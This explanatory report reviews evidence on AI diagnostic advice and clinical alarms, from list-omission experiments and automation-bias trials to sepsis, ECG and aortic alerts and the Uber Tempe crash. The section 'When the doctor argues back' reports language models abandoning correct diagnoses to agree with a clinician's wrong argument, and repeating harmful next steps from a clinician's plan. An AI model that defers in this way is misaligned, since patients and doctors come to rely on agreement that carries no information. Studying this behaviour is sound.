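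A fixed list would also cause false alarms. If a program tested every patient for ten conditions and each test had a specificity of 95%, about 40% of patients with none of the ten would get at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent. The program could reduce false alarms by ruling out most conditions with questions and ordering tests only for those that remained above their thresholds. To find out whether the list was worth using, researchers would have to run the same model with and without it on patients who mostly had nothing serious, and count the emergencies caught and needless tests ordered in each case.

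## Experiments with people who use AI advice

A program that keeps a dangerous possibility on its list protects a patient only if someone acts on it, and in medicine that person is usually a doctor. In a hypothetical example, a doctor misses a certain danger in 20% of the patients who have it, and a program misses it in 10%. If their errors are independent and either can alert the other, the danger is missed in only 2% of those patients. If the doctor adopts the program's list, the figure is 10%, and if the program copies the doctor's list, it is 20%. Researchers have found copying in both directions.

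### Causes missing from a list

Psychologists studied incomplete lists long before language models existed. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of the reasons a car may fail to start. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups of students saw diagrams with three of the six named branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. The instructions warned that the named causes probably didn't cover all possibilities.

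People who allowed for the missing branches would have moved those branches' whole share to "all other problems". The table gives the average estimates for one of the shortened diagrams, from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). The researchers repeated this part of the experiment with professional mechanics.

| Cause | Students, full diagram | Students, short diagram | Mechanics, full diagram | Mechanics, short diagram |
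|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 48.3% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | missing | 10.8% | missing |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | missing | 24.8% | missing |
| Mischief | 5.1% | missing | 2.5% | missing |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 21.5% |
| "All other problems" with full allowance | – | 46.8% | – | 44.1% |

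The students moved only about a sixth of the missing share to "all other problems" and gave the rest to the causes they could see. When the diagram left out the other three branches instead, students gave "all other problems" 22.7% when it should have had 61.1%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start.

The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for the students, although only 29 mechanics took part. Slovic and colleagues therefore seem too harsh in calling the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who knew more about a subject adjusted better for missing causes, but not completely.

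These experiments take their correct figures from other people's estimates, not from repair records. The error may also be partly reasonable. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested credibility as one explanation, since a reader may assume that whoever drew the diagram included the main causes. A doctor who trusts an AI system could make the same assumption about its list.

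Suppose a doctor would give a clot in the lungs a 3% chance after reading a complete list, but the program's list omits it. If the doctor moves only 16% to 41% of that probability to "other causes", the clot keeps a 0.5% to 1.2% chance, which is below the 1.8% threshold for testing. These experiments didn't test probabilities this small, so the calculation is only an illustration. But it suggests that adding "other causes are possible" to a list gives little protection against an omission.

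### A wrong idea that comes early

In an experiment by Al Essa and colleagues, a misleading detail at the start of a case made medical students read faster and diagnose less accurately. Each student diagnosed twelve cases: four without a misleading detail, four with one at the start and four with one at the end. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens so the experimenters could time each part.

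After reading an early detail, students spent 10% less time per word on the history and 16% less on the physical examination. When examining a patient with chest pain, a doctor might notice that the blood pressure differs between the arms, a sign of a torn aorta. An AI answer at the top of the screen could have a similar effect, but this is a guess because the experiment involved no AI.

Showing the AI's answer last might not help much. The students gave the diagnosis suggested by the misleading detail in 33% of cases when the detail came first, 30% when it came last, and 13% when it was absent. The difference in accuracy between the early and late positions could be due to chance. A late AI answer may therefore still change the doctor's diagnosis, even if it doesn't affect how the doctor reads the case.

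An AI answer also differs from a clinical detail because it contains no new facts about the patient. That could make it easier for doctors to discount, or harder if they think the program draws on more medical knowledge than they have. Experience probably matters too. Al Essa and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which misleading details had no effect on physicians who knew the diseases well, but they also report that residents in other studies made errors much like the students'.

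### How a doctor's opinion changes a model's answer

Doctors often tell a language model what they suspect before asking for its view. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how this affects eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in 21 versions with different settings for how long a model reasons. The researchers gave each version 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, first without and then with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps. They instructed the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician, and ran every combination 20 times.

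When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than they did alone. Some of this gain must come from copying the list. In another condition, the researchers deleted the right diagnosis from the clinician's list and replaced the next steps with poor ones. The models then included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often than they did alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while the rates for the two versions of Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

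So a model can leave out a disease it would have named on its own if it first reads a list that omits that disease. This resembles the result with the car diagrams, although the poor next steps may have contributed. Doctors often make such omissions too. Lopez and colleagues also examined 92 answers by 28 clinicians from an earlier study, and 25 of the answers left out both the right diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it.

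Clinicians had judged 246 of the poor next steps harmful, on a scale from mild harm to death. The table shows how many of these the models repeated, averaged over the 21 versions.

| Possible harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The first column overstates the danger of a single conversation, because a step counts even if the model repeated it in only one of 20 runs. It also includes harmful steps that the model might have proposed without seeing the clinician's plan. The high-reasoning version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 31% of the severe steps at least once, but reading the clinician's plan raised its average overlap with the harmful steps by at most half a percentage point, compared with 34 points for GPT-4o. The last row is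 the least certain, because the published percentages imply that only 27 steps could have led to death.

### When the doctor argues back

Lopez and colleagues then asked each model to choose one diagnosis from its list. If the choice was wrong, a simulated clinician argued for the right diagnosis. If it was right, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The table shows how often selected models changed their answer.

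| Model | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o agreed with nearly everything, so the clinician could learn almost nothing from its agreement. GPT-5 with reasoning rarely gave up a right answer, but it also rejected most correct objections. It may have rejected so many partly because the cases a stronger model still gets wrong are likely to be harder.

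GPT-5, run without reasoning, was more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when it came with reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less likely to, accepting the wrong diagnosis 43% of the time with reasons and 74% without them. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an explicit argument but treat a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgement. They didn't test this explanation.

### Remedies for copying

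The simplest remedy is to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half the runs. As the earlier table shows, this removes most of the harmful steps, including 83.5% of those that could cause death. It also removes some useful ones. When the clinician's plan was good, the filter kept 73.1% of the helpful steps and discarded 20.5%.

This loss matters more for dangerous alternatives than the average suggests, because the vote deletes a scan for a rare disease if the model proposes it in only six of 20 runs. A system could apply the vote only to treatments and invasive procedures, and keep every proposed question or low-risk test for a doctor to review. Lopez and colleagues didn't test this approach.

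The researchers tested three prompts on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the first, the clinician began the message by saying they were not confident in their reasoning. In the second, the system prompt described the user as inexperienced. The third combined the two. All three prompts largely restored the correct diagnoses that the models had lost, without reducing the benefit of a good clinician's list. The share of moderately harmful steps that the models repeated in most runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%.

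The prompts helped least with the most dangerous steps. The share of potentially fatal steps that appeared in at least one run fell only from 29.6% to 23.5%. For GPT-5, that share was 40.7% without a prompt and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one.

A doctor also has to know when to express doubt. Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge which of two causes of death was more common and to give the odds that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. The participants weren't doctors assessing patients, but a doctor who feels equally sure of a wrong diagnosis won't add a warning to the message to the model. Software could add the warning to every message, because it did no measurable harm when the clinician was right.

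### Doctors who receive right and wrong advice

All the clinicians who argued with the models were simulated. Three randomised trials in Pakistan tested real physicians, who diagnosed six written cases each.

The first trial compared 58 physicians with and without access to GPT-4o. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), those with access scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The less experienced physicians benefited most. The trial didn't give anyone deliberately wrong advice, so it shows the value of ordinary AI help.

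The model alone scored higher on average than the physicians who used it, but the physicians did better in about a third of cases. Physicians can therefore leave out correct parts of the model's answer as well as fix its mistakes. The averages don't show how often they left out a dangerous disease that the model had correctly included.

A second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, did use wrong advice. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT-4o recommendations for six cases, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of those cases. All the physicians could also use conventional resources and ignore the AI.

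| Score | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These scores average all six cases. If the errors had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three was about twice as large, or roughly 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first choice. Training and free choice didn't prevent the physicians from following bad advice. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. Its scores can't safely be compared with the 42.6% from the first trial, because the participants and the scoring may have differed.

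The third trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a remedy. All 72 trained physicians had access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which again contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

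The trial tested both cues together, so the traffic light may account for all of the effect or only part of it. The light also rated whether the advice was accurate, not whether it was safe, so "heartburn" could get a green light for a patient with a 1% chance of a torn aorta. The three rating models might also all miss the same danger, in which case their agreement would wrongly reassure the doctor.

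### What the scores leave out

These trials score more than the final diagnosis, but they don't separately score whether participants considered dangerous alternatives. In the trial with inserted errors, three physicians graded each participant's list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the participant was in. A participant could lose points for leaving out either a torn aorta or a harmless condition, and the total score doesn't show which was missed.

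The separate score for the first-choice diagnosis is an even weaker measure of whether doctors considered dangerous possibilities. Under the scoring in MedPath's trial record, the best diagnosis earns 18 points, a reasonable alternative 9 and a wrong one 0. A doctor who correctly names heartburn gets all 18 points whether or not they considered aortic dissection. Al Essa and colleagues also asked only for the most likely diagnosis, so a student who answered "heartburn" might still have ranked dissection second.

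Lopez and colleagues come closer, because they counted whether the disease the patient turned out to have appeared anywhere on the model's list. But keeping a danger under consideration is also right for many patients who turn out not to have it. To measure that, a trial would need cases where the final diagnosis was harmless but the early evidence couldn't exclude a danger. It would then have to score whether the doctor tested for the danger or gave a sound reason not to.

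### The order and form of advice

For models that readily agree, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's list before telling it what the clinician thinks, so that the clinician's mistakes don't affect the list. But a clinician who reads the list before examining the evidence may be influenced by the model's mistakes, and the student experiment gives some reason to worry about this.

Software could avoid both problems by running the model on the patient's record and hiding its list of possible conditions until the doctor has entered their own. An ordinary program could then combine the two lists, keeping every dangerous condition that appears on either one. Using a language model to combine them would bring back the risk of copying. The combined list would be longer and probably lead to more tests.

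None of these trials compared giving physicians the AI's advice before they made their own list with giving it afterward. In both trials with deliberate errors, the physicians chose whether to consult the AI.

The experiments also did not compare a list with a single answer. The results with car diagrams suggest that a single answer is riskier because it omits every alternative, but they did not test this directly, since even the shortened diagrams named three causes. A list also has a drawback. Slovic and colleagues argue that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, because people then find it easier to imagine. In one of their studies, people estimated that botulism killed 183 Americans a year, when the real number was about two. A doctor who reads "aortic dissection" on every list may order too many scans, so the list should give each condition's probability and the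 evidence that would change it.

AI advice can also be a question. Managed Healthcare Executive describes BODHI, a framework by Maximin Lange and colleagues that makes models express uncertainty and ask for missing information. It raised the share of cases in which one model asked an appropriate question from under 8% to 97%, and for another model from zero to about 74%. Lange and colleagues have tried BODHI only on written cases, so the results measure the models' behaviour, not the decisions of doctors who use them.

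Doctors could also get a second check that alerts them only when their plan leaves a danger unaddressed. After the doctor had formed an opinion, it would flag any condition on a fixed must-not-miss list that was still possible and that the doctor had neither ordered a test for nor recorded a reason to exclude. The check wouldn't have to identify the right diagnosis. The traffic light is the most similar feature tested in these trials, but it appeared with every recommendation and assessed the content of the advice, so it doesn't show how a check that appears only when a danger is unaddressed would perform.

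Such a check would have to raise alerts rarely enough that doctors kept paying attention to them. If it covers ten conditions and the patient has an eleventh, a doctor may also take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is missing, much as the students did with the shortened diagram. The screen could list the ten conditions to show what the check covers, though the car experiments suggest that doctors would still think too little about the eleventh.

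## Medical systems in use: missed cases, false alarms and outcomes

When a condition is rare, most alarms for it are false, even if the alarm is accurate. Suppose 0.5% of a hospital's patients have a dangerous condition, and an alarm for it has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. Of 10,000 patients, 50 have the condition, and the alarm catches 47 or 48 of them. It also goes off for 995 of the 9,950 patients without the condition, or about 21 false alarms for each true one.

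A more sensitive alarm hardly improves this ratio. At 99% sensitivity, there would still be 20 false alarms for each true one, whereas 99% specificity would reduce that to about two.

Staff who keep answering alarms and finding nothing wrong tend to answer the next one more slowly, or not at all. This is *alarm fatigue*, and it can cancel the benefit of a more sensitive alarm. Suppose the hospital first sets its alarm to a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. There are seven or eight false alarms for each true one, and staff act on 90% of alarms, so 72% of patients with the condition get a prompt response. The hospital then lowers the threshold to reach the 95% and 90% of the first example. If staff now act on only 70% of alarms, the share of patients who get a prompt response falls to about 67%. The program misses fewer patients than before, but the hospital misses more. (The response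 rates are invented.)

### Epic's sepsis alarm

Many American hospitals use an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Sepsis affects a few percent of hospital patients, far more than aortic dissection does, so a sepsis alarm should produce fewer false alarms for each true one. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a sepsis alarm that updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes.

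*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of a sepsis prediction program on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The program raised an alarm in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, with about seven false alarms for each. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics on time, so staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

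Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was over who had sepsis and when it began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise. Hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses most need a good alarm, but Epic's did worse there, according to the university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

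In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. The first version used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so it could raise an alarm after a doctor had already started treatment. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. For each health system, the researchers chose the threshold at which the alarm caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

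| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alarms per sepsis case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis patients left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity if those patients count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The first row counts each patient once, and the second counts every score above the threshold, which is closer to what a nurse would see if the software showed every such score. Suppressing repeat alarms for eight hours greatly reduces their number but doesn't make them more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* also found a large gap, with 14.5% of alarms correct when each patient was counted once and 4% when each prediction was counted separately.

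Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having a blood count. The program gives no usable warning for these patients. Doctors had probably already recognised sepsis in many of them, so the last row may overstate how many the hospital would miss.

The second version is clearly better than the first, whose alarms were correct 7% to 14% of the time at the same four systems. When the second version was right, it typically warned 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics or a test for sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 out of 100 in Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting.

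This evaluation counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, the most important cases for this report, therefore counted as not having it, and correct alarms for them counted as false. The evaluation also didn't measure whether the alarm reduced deaths.

### Patients whose alarms get a quick answer

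There is some evidence on deaths for another sepsis alarm, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients and that researchers analysed 6,877 of them. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alarm within three hours than when they didn't, and treats this as evidence that the alarm can improve outcomes.

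The comparison can't establish this, because clinicians decided which alarms to answer quickly. They may have answered sooner when a patient had obvious signs of infection and no other illness to confuse the diagnosis, and taken longest on overloaded wards. Either difference could affect survival regardless of the alarm. Clinicians may also have hurried to the sickest patients first, which would bias the result in the opposite direction. Researchers can adjust for age, blood pressure and other recorded facts, but not for what a doctor noticed at the bedside and didn't record. Both groups also had an alarm, so the study compared faster responses with slower ones, not having TREWS with not having it.

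Randomised trials avoid this problem, but few exist for sepsis alarms. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies had measured effects on care or patients. In one of them, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when an alarm was used, compared with about 60% without one. Of two controlled trials covered by *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, one found shorter stays and fewer deaths with sepsis monitoring, and the other found no material effect.

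### Randomised trials of heart alerts

The strongest evidence that an alert can save lives comes from a trial in Taiwan. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomised 15,965 patients under the care of 39 physicians. A program read each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimated the risk of death. In the intervention group, the program warned the physician if the estimated risk was above the 95th percentile of the general population, which happened for about 10% of these patients.

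Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group and 4.3% in the control group had died. This is one fewer death per 143 patients, although the confidence interval for the hazard ratio (0.70 to 0.99) includes an effect close to zero. Among patients with a high-risk ECG, the death rate was about 31% lower with the alert. These patients also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group, so the benefit required more staff and beds.

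Among high-risk patients, 0.2% of the intervention group died from heart disease, compared with 2.4% of the control group. If a tenth of each group was at high risk, that is a difference of only one or two deaths against roughly 19. If the groups were the same size, the intervention group had about 56 fewer deaths overall, so most of the difference must have come from other causes of death or from patients who weren't at high risk. The high-risk ECGs also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis in the control group, so the program may detect general frailty as well as heart disease.

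The Educated Patient's *ECG alerts powered by AI could reduce deadly cardiac events* quotes the warning's instruction to physicians to "intensively attend to the patient's conditions". The warning did not name a disease. Such an alert may help a doctor reconsider a harmless diagnosis without suggesting a dangerous one. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the warning reduced deaths. Several of them may profit from the program's use outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

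A similar trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, did not have the same success. It tested a program that used ECGs to flag hospital patients whose hearts might be pumping too weakly. Doctors ordered an ultrasound scan of the heart for 17.1% of patients with the program and 17.3% without it. An alert is unlikely to change the outcome if it doesn't lead doctors to order this confirming test, and 4.3% of patients died with the program, compared with 4.5% without it.

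*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a review, describes two trials in which the program looked for one dangerous condition. In the first, with 43,234 patients, an ECG alert for a severe type of heart attack shortened the median time from arrival to reopening the artery from 96 to 82 minutes. The second, with 1,232 patients, tested screening for heart failure around childbirth using an ECG and a digital stethoscope. Screening found weak heart pumping in 4.1% of patients, compared with 2.0% under usual care. These figures don't show how many of the extra patients would have become ill without treatment.

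### An alarm for torn aortas

An alarm for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, would be most useful for patients whose doctors suspect something else. *A Deep Learning System for Rapid and Accurate Warning* (Hu, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes iAorta, which is designed for these patients. More than half of Chinese patients with acute chest pain first get a plain CT scan because doctors suspect a less serious illness. Tears are hard to see on a plain scan, which doesn't use the injected dye that makes blood vessels stand out. iAorta analyses the scan and warns the radiologist if it finds signs of a tear or a related emergency.

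*Revolutionising acute aortic syndrome diagnosis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot in one hospital. Among 15,584 emergency patients who had a plain scan, 22 had an aortic emergency, and iAorta flagged 21 of them. Its specificity was 99.4%, which implies about 93 false alarms, or four to five for each true alarm. That ratio is much better than in the first example, even though the disease is rarer. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that only 2.7% of dye scans for suspected aortic emergencies find one, which means 36 negative scans for each positive one.

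The low number of false alarms may not hold for other patients. In earlier tests on patients who had all received a dye scan, specificity was 93% to 95%. At that specificity, the pilot would have produced between 800 and 1,100 false alarms. With only 22 cases, the true sensitivity could also be below 80%.

Wang and colleagues compare the average time to diagnosis in the pilot, 102 minutes, with a median of 4.3 hours in an international registry. The registry covers other hospitals, an earlier period and only one type of tear, so the gap doesn't measure iAorta's effect. They also argue that the absence of an alarm reliably rules out an emergency because nearly all patients without an alarm are healthy. This is weak evidence, since a program that never raised an alarm would have been right about 99.86% of the patients in this pilot.

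### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Each of these alarms covers only the dangers its developers chose in advance. A language model that reads the patient's notes could in principle warn of any danger. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, added one to its record system in 2024. Its clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians, could press a button to get advice from GPT-4o.

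In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from 16 clinics. In 24 (1.6%), the model's response had major gaps in reasoning or misleading information. One of these responses, for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen, didn't include a pregnancy test. Such pain can come from a pregnancy outside the womb, which can cause fatal bleeding. Another 15% of responses considered alternative diagnoses only partially.

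The reviewers found that 230 of the clinical officers' own notes (16%) omitted a critical diagnosis, compared with 37 of the model's responses (2.5%). The model had an advantage because it read the notes first and only had to add what was missing. But a second check is supposed to work that way, and this one seems to have widened the list of possible diagnoses considerably.

The advice often did not change the patient's care. In 362 consultations, clinicians continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model. They reduced or removed a risk in 118. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations, and clinicians followed it fully or partly in 67. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by this advice.

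Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice, and conclude that they were much more likely to follow harmful advice. A simpler explanation may be that clinicians could follow some of the harmful advice by changing nothing, while helpful advice required extra work. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found many in which the model had endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. Trust probably matters too. In a separate study, Penda's clinicians said they had lost confidence in the tool when its advice didn't fit local conditions, which resembles alarm fatigue.

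This review had no control group, and clinicians chose when to ask for advice, so it can't show whether the tool made care safer. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), by Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without a later version of the tool. Those with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but only after efforts to encourage them to use it.

A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better with the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in 2026, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. According to ReachMD, the rates were 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians with the tool made better decisions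 and kept better notes, and their patients had lower antibiotic costs.

The result is evidence against a large benefit for ordinary patients, but it provides little evidence about rare dangers. If one patient in 1,000 had a dangerous disease and clinicians missed half of these cases, each group in the trial would include only two or three missed cases. A trial would need about 190,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that the tool halved the number of missed cases, and more if it randomised clinicians instead of patients.

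Individual cases show that such a benefit is possible. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Penda clinician, credits the tool with alerting her to a possible heart defect in a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One case doesn't show how often the tool catches a danger, or how many children it sends to a specialist needlessly.

### How missed cases come to light

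A hospital's records show how often an alarm goes off and what staff do next, but they reveal a case that both the program and the doctors missed only if the patient comes back. A program can therefore appear to miss nothing if nobody follows up the patients it didn't flag.

One solution is to work backwards from the eventual diagnoses. The Swedish study *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome* did this, using national registers to follow up 630,275 emergency visits. It found 16 missed cases, or about one in 39,000 visits, so a doctor could work for years without learning of one. Two of the 16 patients had gone home, and the others were in hospital but had not had the right scan. Registers still omit patients who die without a diagnosis.

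Another solution is to examine every patient twice. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used this method at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after advice from a language model. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient and assessed the plans without knowing which one the model had influenced. Patients also had laboratory tests for common conditions. The second examination and the tests can reveal an illness missing from the health worker's notes, which a review of records like the one in Kenya can't do. But a physician has to examine every patient, and two clinics would see few cases of any rare disease.

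A third approach is to count all deaths, as the Taiwanese ECG trial did. This count includes a death from a missed disease even if nobody ever identifies the disease. But it also includes deaths from all other causes, so only a very large trial can detect a small effect.

### The case against wide nets

A program that keeps many dangers under consideration will lead to more tests. The table estimates the harm from radiation in scans of the aorta, using the 0.15% cancer risk per scan from the model by Thokala and colleagues and assuming that a scan finds every tear.

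| Who gets a dye scan | Scans per aortic emergency found | Cancers per 100 emergencies found |
|---|---|---|
| Every emergency patient with chest pain (one case in 980) | 980 | 147 |
| Patients whose doctors suspect an aortic emergency (2.7% have one) | 37 | 6 |
| Patients flagged by iAorta in the pilot | 5 | 1 |

The comparison is rough because the cancer risk depends on the patient's age and a cancer may take decades to appear, while an untreated tear can kill within days. The dye can also cause allergic reactions and kidney damage. Hu and colleagues add that a dye scan in China costs about five times as much as a plain one.

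False alarms also take up time and space that other patients need. In the 2021 Michigan evaluation, Epic's first sepsis alarm flagged about 19 patients a day who didn't have sepsis. If an emergency department with 200 patients a day used the alarm from the first example, it would investigate 20 people a day who didn't have the condition to find one who did. If each of those 20 stayed three hours longer, they would fill two and a half beds around the clock, and some of the patients waiting for those beds would have other dangerous conditions.

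Unlike a false alarm, *overdiagnosis* is the correct detection of an abnormality that would never have caused harm, so treating it brings only risks. The trial of screening around childbirth found about 21 extra cases of weak heart pumping per 1,000 women. Some of these women may have avoided serious heart failure, while others may have taken drugs for a weakness that would have gone away. Researchers would have to compare the women's health in both groups over a longer period to learn whether the extra diagnoses helped.

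One argument for wider nets is that an alarm doesn't have to lead straight to a scan. Wong and colleagues suggest that a nurse or a team discussion could first separate true alarms from false ones. If the alarm in the first example is followed by a bedside check with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, and the check's errors are independent of the alarm's, the number of false alarms per true one falls from 21 to about four. The combined sensitivity is still 90%. The first stage can also be very cheap. iAorta uses scans that patients have already had, and Agweyu and colleagues put the computing cost of the Kenyan tool at half a US cent per consultation.

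This reply is convincing for a few well-chosen conditions, but less so for a long list. Wang and colleagues hope to use the same plain scans to look for blood clots in the lungs, a ruptured gullet and some heart attacks. If the alarms for these three conditions were each as specific as iAorta, all four together would have produced about 370 false alarms in the two-month pilot instead of 93. A bedside check would remove many of them, but staff would have to do it four times as often.

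## Accident investigations: automated driving

When an automated car hits someone, the failure is obvious, whereas a hospital may never learn of a case that both its doctors and its alarm missed. The car also records what its software detected, predicted and planned in the seconds before the crash. Investigators used such records to reconstruct a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a crash in San Francisco in 2023 in which an automated car dragged an injured woman along the road.

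### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, Uber was testing a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. An Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Shortly before 10 p.m., the car was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, in the right-hand lane of a road with street lighting. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

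The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated the crash. The table combines the timelines in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and its more technical *Vehicle Automation Report*. "None" in the last column means the software planned no response to the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Planned action |
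|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
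| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Hold back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sound an alert and slow down gradually |

The car slowed slightly before the emergency only because the software was preparing for a right turn. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

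### How the software lost her path

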